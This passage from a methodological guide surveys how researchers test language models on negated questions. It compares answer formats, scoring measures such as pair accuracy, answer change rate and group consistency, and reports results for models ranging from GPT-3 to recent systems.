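With step-by-step instructions and no solved examples, GPT-4.1 chose wrongly on 6.4% of the 1,261 items and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 8.5%. When the prompt gave only a definition, the error rates were 11.9% and 12.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors with the step-by-step instructions work out to 97 choices of the local negation, eight of the contradiction and one of the paraphrase. These 2025 models almost never mistook a paraphrase for a negation, and their main difficulty was deciding how much of the sentence the "not" should cover. The sentences come from encyclopedic text and are often long, so the error rates are weak evidence about short commonsense questions.

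So and colleagues also tested people, who did well on average, though some found the distinctions hard. The researchers wrote the full and local negations by hand because language models often produced the wrong kind. Testers who use a model to generate negated questions should therefore check the questions themselves.

Testers also can't take negated items straight from a collection of contradictions. *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (2025) started with 275,000 sentences, each paired with a contradicting one, and used the language model Qwen3 to pick out the exact negations, which came to 79,595, or 29%. The share is approximate because a model did the sorting, but most of the contradictions were evidently not exact negations.

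### A checklist for accepting an item

1. At least two people, working separately, judge the original triple valid.
2. The negated question differs from the affirmative one only by "not" or "n't", attached to the relation. The head stays as it was.
3. The same people agree that the stored tail would be a wrong answer to the negated question. If it could be right in ordinary circumstances, drop the item.
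4. The tester has collected other common answers to the affirmative question, so that they do not pass as correct answers to the negated one.
5. People who have not seen the stored tail can give at least one answer to the negated question that others accept. There may be many such answers.
6. Raters score naturalness separately from truth. Keep odd items that have agreed answers, but mark them so that their results can be compared with the rest.
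7. The tester publishes the agreement between annotators and the number of items dropped at each step.

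## Choosing how the model must answer

A tester with a set of sound triples must still choose how the model should answer. Rezaei and Reformat let GPT-3 answer freely and needed nine people to rate each answer. A program can score a yes or no, a choice among options or a short sentence, so those formats take far less human work, but they do not all measure the same ability. In 2023, researchers gave false facts to text-davinci-002, the model that Rezaei and Reformat had tested. It rejected 86% of them when asked yes-or-no questions, but got only about half of them right when it had to write sentences about the same facts.

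### The same facts as questions and as sentences

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Say What You Mean!*, obtained these figures with 4,000 triples from ConceptNet, half of them true and half false. They gave each triple to the model in two ways. For the false triple (lion, located at, ocean), they asked in one prompt whether lions live in the ocean, and the right answer was "no". In the other, they listed the three parts of the triple as keywords and asked for a short, factual sentence based on them. To get this right, the model had to add the negation itself, as in "Lions don't live in the ocean".

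Neither prompt contains the word "not". The test shows whether a model will deny something false, which is related to answering "Where do lions not live?" but is a different task.

A program scored both formats. It checked each sentence for negation words, which had to be present if the triple was false and absent if it was true. Chen and colleagues also judged 100 sentences by hand, accepting only those that made sense and kept to the keywords. The program agreed with them in 95% of cases.

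| Model | Solved examples in prompt | True facts, yes or no | False facts, yes or no | True facts, sentence | False facts, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (3 billion parameters) | 2 | 79.1% | 84.0% | 96.5% | 19.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | 2 | 81.7% | 86.1% | 92.9% | 48.7% |
| text-davinci-002 | 10 | 84.1% | 84.7% | 88.9% | 61.4% |
| text-davinci-003 | 10 | 89.0% | 79.5% | 91.1% | 73.6% |
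| ChatGPT | 10 | 81.5% | 85.7% | 90.4% | 78.4% |

The paper gives one of these numbers as 48.7% in the main results and 51.4% in a later comparison. Only 51.4% fits the 72.1% average it reports for true and false facts together. The gap between the formats is large with either figure.

Chen and colleagues called the mismatch a "belief conflict". Later papers, including *RankAlign* (2025), study a broader version called the generator-validator gap, in which a model writes answers that it would reject if asked to judge them. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out that generating and validating differ even for a consistent model. A validator only has to accept or reject each response, while a generator must also divide its probability among all the correct responses.

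Much of the gap in the table comes from a bias towards writing affirmative sentences. A model that never wrote a negation would score 100% on the true facts and 0% on the false ones. With two examples, switching text-davinci-002 from answering questions to writing sentences raised its score on true facts by 11 points and lowered its score on false facts by about 35. The average of the two fell by only 12 points, from 83.9% to 72.1%. The bias can also go the other way. With ten examples, the original GPT-3 wrote so many negations that it scored 79.8% on false facts and 30.9% on true ones. Anyone using this format should therefore report the two scores separately.

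Some of the sentences counted as errors were true. For the triple (person, desires, eat alone), which the data set labels false, text-davinci-002 wrote that some people desire to eat alone. The program marked the sentence wrong because it contained no negation.

The mix of relations is also uneven. Of the 2,000 false triples, 1,084 concern what someone or something desires, compared with 73 of the true ones. Answering "no" to every question about desires and "yes" to all the others would give 75% accuracy without any knowledge of the subject. Both formats used the same triples, so this imbalance cannot explain the gap between the formats, but a new test should balance true and false items within each relation.

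### Why the sentences came out affirmative

To test whether keywords are simply harder to read than a question, Chen and colleagues swapped the inputs, using ten examples in each prompt. When text-davinci-002 had to say yes or no to a list of keywords, its accuracy fell by only about four points and stayed similar for true and false facts. When it had to write a sentence in reply to a question, its score rose almost to the level of the yes-or-no format.

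They attribute the second result to the habit of answering a question with "yes" or "no" and then restating the fact. Without examples in the prompt, 85% of the sentences text-davinci-002 wrote in reply to questions began with one of those words. With ten examples, fewer than 4% did, so an explicit "no" cannot have produced the good scores, although the model may still have determined the answer before writing the sentence.

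Another explanation is that three of the four prompts ask whether the fact is true, while the original keyword prompt asks for a factual sentence based on the keywords. A model can easily treat those keywords as something to assert. If so, the sentence format measures whether a model corrects a false idea without being asked to check it. This is worth measuring because users' requests often contain false assumptions, but a failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

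Word association also played a part. For each triple, Chen and colleagues counted how often the words of the head, or subject *s*, occurred together with the words of the tail, or object *o*, in about 1.7 million sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of everyday facts. They then divided by the number of possible word pairs:

C(s, o) = Σᵢ Σⱼ cooccur(wᵢ, wⱼ) / (l_s × l_o)

Here wᵢ is a word in the subject, wⱼ is a word in the object, and l_s and l_o are the numbers of words in each, excluding function words such as "the". In the group with the highest counts, above 1,000, three of the best models did worse on false facts but did best on true ones. For example, "worm" and "bird" often occur together, and text-davinci-002 wrote that worms can eat birds.

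This supports the idea that models follow associations, but the top group accounts for only a small part of the errors. It contained 126 of the 2,000 false triples. With ten examples, text-davinci-002 failed on about 770, so even if it had failed on all 126, they would make up about a sixth of its errors. The triples in that group may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as their relations.

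Small changes to the prompt changed the scores substantially. When Chen and colleagues kept five true examples but raised the number of false ones from five to fifteen, the model correctly negated more false facts and did no worse on true ones. They also added words such as "usually" to the examples, which raised text-davinci-002's score from 61.4% to 70.1% on false facts and from 88.9% to 90.9% on true ones. Some of the original errors may therefore have come from facts with exceptions.

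Finally, they had the model reason before writing the sentence. One version used a short deduction, for instance that intelligent beings can think, computers cannot, and so computers are not intelligent beings. The other first stated a related fact, such as that a shoe is a type of footwear, before denying that shoes have sleeves. These are the results for text-davinci-002:

| Examples | Reasoning | True facts | False facts | Average |
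|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 92.9% | 51.4% | 72.1% |
| 2 | Deduction | 87.0% | 57.3% | 72.1% |
| 2 | Related fact | 89.1% | 55.5% | 72.2% |
| 10 | None | 88.9% | 61.4% | 75.1% |
| 10 | Deduction | 84.3% | 70.7% | 77.5% |
| 10 | Related fact | 85.5% | 69.2% | 77.4% |

With two examples, reasoning made the model write more negations but no more correct sentences overall. With ten examples, the overall score rose by a little over two points. For Codex, a related model trained on program code, deduction with ten examples lowered the average from 81.0% to 78.3%. Scores on the false facts improved in every case, so reporting only those would have hidden the cases where overall accuracy did not improve.

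### When a model prefers one answer

Chen and colleagues treated the yes-or-no answers as what the model believes. The trouble is that a model can say "no" because it does not know. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, put the same factual questions to four models in two formats, yes or no and a choice between two statements. For each format they computed Δ, the accuracy on questions whose answer is no minus the accuracy on questions whose answer is yes. Their score for negative bias is half the difference between the formats:

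NBS = ½ (Δ_yes/no − Δ_options)

A positive score means that the model is more biased towards "no" when it has to generate the word itself. On questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge, the score was positive in 24 of 28 model and data set combinations. Chain of thought usually increased the bias. Allowing the model to reply that the question was unanswerable usually reduced the bias, but also removed some correct answers.

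This weakens Chen and colleagues' reading only a little. Text-davinci-002 answered "yes" to 82% of the true facts, so it was not answering "no" to everything, but it could still have defaulted to "no" for less familiar triples.

True-or-false judgements have the same weakness, and a negation in the sentence can make it worse. García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*, generated 381,300 sentences from WordNet, a database of word meanings and the relations between them. They made false statements by swapping in an unrelated word, and wrote affirmative and negated versions of each sentence. The table shows one example of each type ("bill" here means a beak) and two models' accuracy on all sentences of that type.

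| Example | Correct judgement | LLaMA 65B | Flan-T5-xxl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills are commonly part of birds. | True | 96.3% | 86.1% |
| Bills are never part of birds. | False | 3.1% | 96.1% |
| Bills are commonly part of human bodies. | False | 1.3% | 94.6% |
| Bills are never part of human bodies. | True | 99.3% | 6.2% |

LLaMA 65B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, answered "True" to nearly everything. Flan-T5-xxl, which had, judged the affirmative sentences well but answered "False" to nearly every negated sentence. A tester who used only negated sentences that were false would therefore conclude that Flan-T5-xxl handled negation almost perfectly.

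García-Ferrero and colleagues therefore added a measure of coherence. A model is coherent on a triple if it gives opposite judgements to the affirmative and negated sentences in every wording, whether or not those judgements are correct. Flan-T5-xxl was coherent on 46.4% of the original triples but on only 1.2% of those with a swapped word. The measure is strict because one triple can produce up to 27 kinds of sentence, and one inconsistent judgement makes the model incoherent on the whole triple.

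The sentences are a poor sample of everyday knowledge. About 74% come from a single pattern about synonyms. Two native speakers checked a sample of 220 and agreed with roughly 90% of the labels, but one thought a person might plausibly say only 20% of the sentences, and the other 46%. The models also had to answer immediately, because the test compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token.

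Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on LLaMA, scored 95.7% overall after training on the data. When trained only on affirmative sentences, however, it got about 6% of the negated ones right, and training on one sentence pattern never carried over to all the others. A model that scores high after training on a format may therefore have learned only the format.

Newer models still have such preferences. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes-or-no questions such as whether someone who is probably coming to a party might be there. Their "competence floor" is the lower of a model's accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and its accuracy on questions whose answer is no. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0%, and one that guesses at random has a floor of 50%. Qwen3 0.6B scored 54.8%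 overall but had a floor of 9.5%, because it nearly always said "yes". Only nine models had a floor above 50%, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 67.5%. The questions tested logical inference, and most models answered without written reasoning, so these figures don't show how accurate the models would be on commonsense questions, but the floor would work just as well as a measure in a commonsense test.

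Hasan and colleagues also found that accuracy depended heavily on how the question was negated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 78.5% of questions correctly when they began with "Is it incorrect that" or a similar phrase, but 17.5% when they began with "Is it not correct that" or an equivalent. The second wording can sound like a request for agreement, so the low score does not show that the model overlooked the "not".

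English also makes replies to negated yes-or-no questions ambiguous. Answering "no" to "Do lions not live in the ocean?" most naturally means that they don't, but a strict reader could take it to mean that they do. It is safer to ask "Do lions live in the ocean?" or "Is it false that lions live in the ocean?"

### Options that combine two answers

Multiple choice avoids the words "yes" and "no" and lets the tester decide which answers compete. Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA*, used it to test negation in the options instead of the question. They started from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. For each question, the language model GPT-4o-mini proposed plausible and implausible answers and narrowed them to three correct and four incorrect ones. A program joined these in pairs with AND, OR or NEITHER/NOR. The dataset has 4,999 questions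 for each of these three types, and another 4,999 in which the four options use different connecting words.

The same question can therefore have different right answers. Under AND, both parts must be plausible, and under OR at least one. Under NEITHER/NOR, the right option is the one whose two parts are both implausible. One question says that Sammy wanted to be where the people were and asks where he might go:

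| Option | Parts that the data set counts as plausible | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NEITHER local events NOR train platforms | Local events | Wrong |
| NEITHER sports arenas NOR train platforms | None | Right |
| NEITHER social venues NOR sports arenas | Social venues | Wrong |
| NEITHER social venues NOR quiet retreats | Social venues | Wrong |

Many people would dispute this answer and say that none of the four options is right, since sports arenas and train platforms are often crowded. Junias and Pacheco also used this item as the first solved example in all their few-shot prompts for NEITHER/NOR, which was an unfortunate choice.

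They report macro-F1, which combines two things for each letter from A to D: how often the model was right when it chose that letter, and how often it chose the letter when it should have. The result is the average over the four letters, and here it is always within a point of plain accuracy. These are the scores without solved examples, on the half of the test questions whose answers people had checked:

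| Model | AND | OR | Mixed | NEITHER/NOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.5 | 70.1 | 61.8 | 39.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.1 | 76.7 | 60.9 | 23.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 70.9 | 53.0 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9 | 62.2 | 41.8 | 13.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.6 | 68.9 | 53.2 | 12.9 |

Random guessing would get about 25% right. The Llama and Qwen models did clearly worse than that on NEITHER/NOR, so they must have favored wrong options. The published errors suggest that they picked the options with the most plausible contents, which is nearly always wrong on these questions. For example, when asked where one buys a glass of wine, Llama 3.1 8B chose "NEITHER licensed restaurant NOR home kitchen", which excludes the most obvious place.

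Junias and Pacheco then divided the task into steps to see where Llama 3.1 8B went wrong. Asked about single answers, it judged 79.4% of them correctly. The other steps gave these accuracies:

| What the model had to do | AND | OR | NEITHER/NOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the connecting word, given the correct verdict on each part | 69.2% | 51.6% | 58.8% |
| Judge each part, while a program applies the connecting word to one option | 74.8% | 90.8% | 71.2% |
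| The same, but with three competing options | 68.4% | 95.6% | 46.8% |
| Read the four options and choose one | 72.0% | 62.2% | 13.9% |

The last two rows are the most informative. When a program applied NEITHER/NOR to the model's own judgements, it found the right option 46.8% of the time, compared with 13.9% when the model did the whole task itself. AND showed no such loss. The model therefore had enough knowledge to do much better on NEITHER/NOR than it did. It was also not good at applying the connecting words in isolation, but OR was the hardest in that test, so a poor grasp of "neither" cannot be the full explanation. The plausible contents of the wrong options probably caused much of the loss.

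Reasoning did not consistently help Llama 3.1 8B. With a chain of thought, its score fell from 13.1 to 8.2 on the questions that people had checked and rose from 7.9 to 10.7 on the rest. Junias and Pacheco tried this only on that model, a small one from 2024, so the result tells us little about larger models trained to reason at length. In all the other prompted tests, they limited replies to three tokens and counted anything but a letter as wrong. This ruled out written reasoning and could have penalised a model that began with "The answer is". But the same limit applied to AND, where scores were high, so it is unlikely to have caused the drop.

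Wrong labels are a bigger concern. When people checked the parts of 250 questions, the resulting answer was right for 89.2% of the AND items but only 73.6% of the NEITHER/NOR items. If the models had answered every mislabelled NEITHER/NOR question correctly and been marked wrong, correcting the labels would raise Gemini 3 Flash Preview's accuracy from 39.9% to at most 66.3%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 14.0% to at most 40.4%. Both would still be well below their AND scores, which are above 80% without any correction. Label errors may therefore explain some of the difference, but not all of it.

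The comparison with people is too small to add much. On ten questions per condition, people got nine right for AND, seven for OR, seven for NEITHER/NOR and nine for the mixed set. A score of seven out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy from about 35% to 93%. The comparison suggests that people do better than Llama 3.3 70B, but it can't show that they do better than Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

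Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) raised Llama 3.1 8B to 89.5 on NEITHER/NOR. Junias and Pacheco take this as a sign that the task can be learned. But if they scored the model against the 250 original labels, as seems likely, it matched 224 of them, although only 184 of those 250 labels were right. It would then have given an answer that people had rejected on at least 40 questions. Presumably it learned, in part, to predict which answers GPT-4o-mini would treat as plausible.

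Models also struggle to reject options in other multiple-choice tests. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), Tam, Wu and colleagues replaced the correct option in exam questions with "None of the above". Scores fell by 30–50% across 28 models, although the models could reason before answering. Replacing a wrong option with the same phrase made little difference. People find such questions harder too. In a study that Tam and colleagues cite, students' average score fell from 61% to 42%. Balepur, Palta and Rudinger found in *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (2023) that models given two options also have more trouble picking the wrong one than the right one.

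### Comparing and combining the formats

Changing the answer format can alter scores even without negation. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 84.7% on multiple-choice exam questions and 59.5% on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. One small model scored 30.3% on the yes-or-no versions, well below the 50% expected from guessing on a single yes-or-no question, so each item probably required several correct answers. Such differences in scoring can contribute to a gap between formats, so it is worth checking for them before attributing the gap to the model.

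| Format | What a correct reply shows | What the score can hide | Who can score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer | The model can find an answer to the negated question itself | Strict or lenient treatment of vague replies; affirmative answers missing from the triple | People, or a model checked against people |
| Yes or no | The model can tell whether a given fact holds | A preference for one answer; "no" as a substitute for "I don't know" | A program |
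| Choice among options | The model can tell the right answer from particular rivals | The pull of plausible rivals; doubtful labels; guessing | A program |
| Written sentence | The model adds a negation when a fact calls for one | Knowledge that the prompt did not ask for; a preference for affirmative sentences | A program, with a sample checked by people |

For a claim about negated commonsense questions, the free answer should be the main measure, because it is the only one of the four that normally requires the model to come up with the answer itself. Yoon and colleagues also used free answers, though not for commonsense questions. The drawback is that the replies take work to judge, so a tester may have to use fewer questions.

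Yes-or-no questions can then help explain the failures. Suppose a model outputs "Lions do not live in the savanna." The tester can start a new conversation and ask "Do lions live in the savanna?" If the model answers "yes", it probably had the fact but failed to apply the negation. If it answers "no", it may lack the fact or be biased toward answering "no". To tell these apart, the tester needs, for each relation, equal numbers of questions whose correct answer is "yes" and questions whose correct answer is "no". The tester should report the accuracy on each group and the lower of the two.

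Multiple choice shows which wrong answers the model tends to choose. For the question of where lions do not live, the options should include the answer to the affirmative question ("savanna"), a correct answer ("ocean") and something of the wrong kind ("Tuesday"). The correct answer should appear equally often in each position. Asking the model to write a sentence as well is worthwhile if it will have to write explanations or correct users' mistakes.

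Scores from different formats need an adjustment for guessing before anyone compares them:

adjusted score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

After correcting for guessing, an accuracy of 60% becomes 20% on yes-or-no questions, where chance is 50%, and 47% on questions with four options, where chance is 25%. No such correction exists for free answers, so reporting the results for each format side by side is better than averaging them.

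The model should also have the same opportunity to reason in every format. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted* (2025) found that models tended to choose "true" or "false" before solving the problem, so the researchers added an instruction to solve it first. If a tester allows reasoning in the free answers but cuts off multiple-choice replies after three tokens, the comparison will mix the effects of format and reasoning. Replies that the program cannot read should be reported separately, since a model that does not follow the instructions may still have understood the negation.

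## Scoring question pairs, and how current models do

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 affirmative questions correctly, and 60 of their negated versions. Its average accuracy is 75%, but it could have answered both questions correctly in anywhere from 50 to 60 pairs, depending on how many of its errors fall in the same pairs.

| Result for the pair | Errors overlap as much as possible | Errors overlap as little as possible |
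|---|---|---|
| Both questions right | 60 | 50 |
| Only the affirmative question right | 30 | 40 |
| Only the negated question right | 0 | 10 |
| Neither right | 10 | 0 |

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in the first row. If p_a is the accuracy on affirmative questions and p_n the accuracy on negated ones, then

max(0, p_a + p_n − 1) ≤ pair accuracy ≤ min(p_a, p_n)

GPT-3 scored 88.7% and 78.7% with the few-shot prompt in Rezaei and Reformat's test, so its pair accuracy could be anywhere from 67.4% to 78.7%. To find the actual value, a tester has to keep the results for each pair together.

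The average also hides the gap between accuracy on affirmative and negated questions. A model that scores 100% on affirmative questions and 50% on negated ones has the same average as one that scores 75% on both.

Even the score on negated questions can be misleading by itself. Suppose a model ignores every "not" and has wrongly learned that penguins live in the Arctic. It will correctly answer "the Arctic" when asked where penguins do not live. A model that ignores negation can thus gain points on negated questions from its factual errors. It gets no credit for this pair under pair accuracy, because it answers the affirmative question wrong.

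### What each measure detects

Pair accuracy detects any failure but does not show what went wrong. Yoon and colleagues therefore use two more measures in sequence. The answer change rate is the share of correctly answered affirmative questions for which the model changes its answer when the question is negated. Category preservation is the share of those changed answers that are the right kind of thing, such as a city when the question asks about capitals.

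In the first column of the table above, the model failed the negated question in 30 of the 90 pairs with a correct affirmative answer. Suppose that in those 30 pairs it repeated its affirmative answer 24 times, gave something of the wrong kind four times, such as "chair" for a question about fruit, and gave a second correct answer to the affirmative question twice, such as "plantain" instead of "banana". The answer change rate is then 66 out of 90, or 73%, and category preservation is 62 out of 66, or 94%.

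Multiplying the affirmative accuracy by these two rates gives 62%, slightly more than the pair accuracy of 60%. The difference comes from the two "plantain" answers, which count as changed answers of the right kind although they are wrong. Such cases should be rare in questions about capitals but more common in commonsense tests.

A model can also do well on all these measures with a stock reply. For example, "on the Moon" correctly answers both where lions do not live and where bread is not located. In their training experiments, Yoon and colleagues check for this by measuring answer diversity, which is 1 minus the most frequent answer's share of the replies in a category. If a model answered "sad" to 40 out of 50 questions about what someone does not feel, its answer diversity would be 20%.

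Group consistency extends pair accuracy to more than two versions of an item. *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) used it for a reading test in which the negation is in a Wikipedia passage instead of the question. Crowdworkers wrote three new versions of each passage, one that paraphrased the negated statement, one that changed what the negation covered, and one that removed the negation. They answered the same questions for all four versions. A model is consistent on a question only if it gives the right answer for every version.

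One passage describes a ban on selling alcohol and on transporting it outside the home. In the version with a changed scope, sales are illegal but transport is not. If the question is whether a resident may take a bottle of wine to a friend's house, the answer is "no" for the original and its paraphrase, and "yes" for the changed scope. The paraphrase is needed to detect a model that changes its answer whenever the wording changes, which a single question pair cannot reveal.

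The best model in 2022 was a 3-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA-v2 that Ravichander and colleagues had trained on CondaQA. It answered 73.3% of the questions correctly but was consistent on only 42.2% of the groups. People answered 91.5% correctly and were consistent on 81% of the groups. Some of the drop is expected, because a group counts as consistent only if all four answers are right. If the answers were independent, the model would get all four right about 29% of the time, and people would about 70% of the time. It is therefore fairer to compare the model's group consistency with the human score of 81% than with its own accuracy.

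Some CondaQA questions require everyday knowledge. In a sample of 100, 10 required knowledge of social norms and 9 required some psychology. But a model that understands a negation in a passage may still fail when the negation is in the question. To apply group consistency to commonsense questions, a tester could ask "Where do lions live?" and "In what kind of place do lions live?", followed by "Where do lions not live?" and "Where don't lions live?"

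| Measure | Fault it detects | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | An error on either question | Whether the model lacked the fact or missed the "not" |
| Answer change rate | Repeating the affirmative answer | A new answer that is also wrong |
| Category preservation | New answers of the wrong kind | A second correct answer to the affirmative question |
| Answer diversity | One stock reply to many questions | Varied replies that are wrong |
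| Group consistency | Answers that depend on the wording | Which version caused the failure |

### Missing knowledge or a missed "not"

Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, tried to separate failures to apply a negation from gaps in knowledge. They call it "negation blindness" when a model answers the affirmative question correctly and then gives the same answer to the negated one. Their BLD score is the share of all question pairs in which this happens.

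Most of the questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with web pages as supporting text. In one example, the text describes Jimi Hendrix setting his guitar on fire at a festival in 1967. Mistral 7B correctly named Hendrix when asked who did this, but also named him when asked who did not.

Kim and colleagues tested four models from 2023 and 2024 in several answer formats. The percentages they report correspond to 356 pairs per format. The last column of the table below is calculated from their figures as the number of repeated answers divided by the number of affirmative questions the model got right, so it equals 100% minus the answer change rate.

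| Format and model | Affirmative right | Negated right | BLD | Repeated when affirmative right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 75.8% | 57.0% | 30.9% | 40.7% |
| Yes or no: Mistral 7B | 91.0% | 66.0% | 31.7% | 34.9% |
| Yes or no: Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6% | 56.7% | 38.5% | 45.5% |
| Yes or no: Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90.2% | 47.5% | 49.7% | 55.1% |
| Free answer: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 89.3% | 55.3% | 43.0% | 48.1% |
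| Free answer: Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 72.2% | 27.8% | 32.5% |
| Free answer: Llama 3.1 8B | 87.9% | 64.9% | 34.3% | 39.0% |
| Free answer: Claude 3.5 Haiku | 84.8% | 69.7% | 26.1% | 30.8% |

The choice of denominator changes one of Kim and colleagues' conclusions. They report that ChatGPT showed the least negation blindness on yes-or-no questions, although Mistral was more accurate. ChatGPT's BLD score was only three pairs lower than Mistral's, 110 against 113. It had also answered 54 fewer affirmative questions correctly, so it had fewer correct answers to repeat. ChatGPT repeated a larger share of its correct answers than Mistral did. Dividing by all pairs lets a model score better by knowing less, even though Kim and colleagues wanted to separate lack of knowledge from negation blindness.

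The yes-or-no results also don't distinguish a model that ignores negation from one that prefers to answer "yes". Kim and colleagues negated the answer within the question, asking, for example, whether "not Jimi Hendrix", meaning someone else, set fire to the guitar. The right reply was always "yes" to the affirmative question and "no" to the negated one, so either kind of model would tend to get the negated question wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored worst in this format but best with free answers, so its yes-or-no score may partly reflect a preference for "yes".

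The free answers avoid that problem, but they seem to have been marked leniently. The figures suggest that a reply to a negated question counted as wrong only if it matched the correct answer to the affirmative question. Missing knowledge could hardly have produced an error under this rule, because a model that does not know about Hendrix will rarely name him by accident. ChatGPT answered the affirmative question correctly in 153 of the 159 pairs where it made such an error, but this does not show that missing knowledge hardly mattered.

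All four models scored below random guessing on the negated multiple-choice questions. Three of the four options were correct and the question excluded the fourth, so guessing would score 75%. ChatGPT and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored about 63% and 65%, and the other two models scored below 33%. All four must have picked the excluded option more often than random guessing would.

Kim and colleagues repeated the free-answer test on a smaller set of questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The four models ranked in the same order, repeating between 40% and 55% of their correct affirmative answers. When they replaced "not" with expressions chosen at random from a longer list, BLD scores stayed in a similar range. However, the list included "hardly", and repeating the affirmative answer to a question with "hardly" is not clearly an error, since someone who hardly smokes a hookah still smokes it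 a little.

### Eight models on factual, logical and visual questions

Yoon and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026. Their benchmark has 105,048 examples, each of which pairs an original question with a negated version. The examples come from six sources, none of which is a commonsense collection.

| Source | Type | A negated item | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Factual | What is not the capital of India? | 37,426 |
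| RippleEdits | Factual | The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not ... | 14,150 |
| PhantomWiki | Logical | Who is not the father-in-law of Vita Herrera? | 5,668 |
| SynthWorlds | Logical | Who did not influence the field of work of Vail Thorne? | 840 |
| GQA | Visual | What is not the color of the clean shirt? | 15,912 |
| PTR | Visual | What is not the color of the sleep area of the bed? | 31,052 |

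The questions are less varied than the total suggests. Each one appears with up to four wordings of the negation, from "not" to "by no means", so the examples come from at most 31,689 original questions. Half of the examples were reserved for the final test.

The next table gives their averages over the sources. Llama and OLMo cannot process images, so their averages cover only the four text sources. The last column gives every model's average over those four sources, calculated from the published results.

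| Model | Affirmative accuracy | Answer change rate | Category preservation | Answer change rate, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 62.6% | 97.8% | 56.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 60.3% | 95.3% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 52.9% | 96.6% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 48.0% | 95.5% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 47.4% | 96.8% | 45.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 46.0% | 93.4% | 46.0% |
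| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 39.1% | 94.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 28.9% | 87.2% | 28.9% |

GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its correct answer in about half the cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 in about two out of five. On the text questions, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer less often than OLMo 3 7B, a small open model that answered far fewer of the affirmative questions correctly. Higher accuracy on affirmative questions evidently did not ensure that a model would apply the "not". Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it.

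The ranking in the table is less certain than it looks. Each model's answer change rate covers only the questions it answered correctly, so a model with more knowledge is tested on a different and probably more obscure set. A fairer comparison of two models would use only the questions both got right. The averages also give every source equal weight, so the 840 SynthWorlds examples count as much as the 37,426 from PopQA. No model changed more than 43% of its answers on SynthWorlds, and including that source lowers every average except Llama's.

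Both closed models did best on the visual questions, where GPT-5.6 Luna changed 59% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 5 changed 71%. On the logical questions, Luna changed 35% and Sonnet 51%. Colors may be easier because the alternatives are few and familiar, whereas a puzzle about invented people requires the model to find another name in the text.

GPT-5.6 Luna screened the questions, answered them and judged all the answers. Three of the researchers checked its judgements on answers from Gemma 3 12B. It agreed with their majority in 98% of the cases where both had judged whether an answer was a repetition, so the answer change rates look reliable for that model. On category preservation, it agreed with the majority in 33 of 39 cases, but there was no case where both rejected an answer, so the check is weak support for rates above 95%. The check didn't cover GPT-5.6 Luna's own answers, so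 it may be lenient towards them, although its low score gives no sign of that.

Models also gave certain answers to negated questions frequently. A model that usually replies "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of some country will often be right, but it is likely to fail when the country is France. Yoon and colleagues compared cases in which a model's frequent answer was the one to avoid with cases in which it was not. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 34.2% of the first group and 53.2% of the second. The first group had the lower rate in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and source. Test sets should therefore include items whose affirmative answer is one of the model's frequent answers to negated questions. If "sad" is a common reply to questions about what someone does not feel, some items should describe people who are sad.

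Almost anyone who types "What is not the capital of Spain?" in a real conversation has made a mistake or is setting a puzzle. A model might therefore answer "Madrid" because it treats the "not" as a mistake, and many users would want it to. Yoon and colleagues report no human scores on the negated questions, so it is unclear how often people would do the same. Their analysis of the models' internal computation suggests another cause, a correction for the "not" that is too weak to displace the original answer.

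A tester can check the first explanation, that models are correcting a slip, by telling the model that the question is meant literally. Comparing the four wordings would also help, since hardly anyone would type "by no means" by accident. If models repeat their answers just as often with that wording as with the others, the first explanation becomes much less plausible.

These results show that some fairly recent models often repeat an answer that the question excludes. They don't give an error rate for commonsense questions, and it is hard to say whether that rate would be higher or lower. "What does PersonX not want to do?" is a more natural question than the one about Spain, which could make it easier. But commonsense questions also have more than one correct affirmative answer, so a model could have a high answer change rate and still be wrong.

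### Proposals with "should not"

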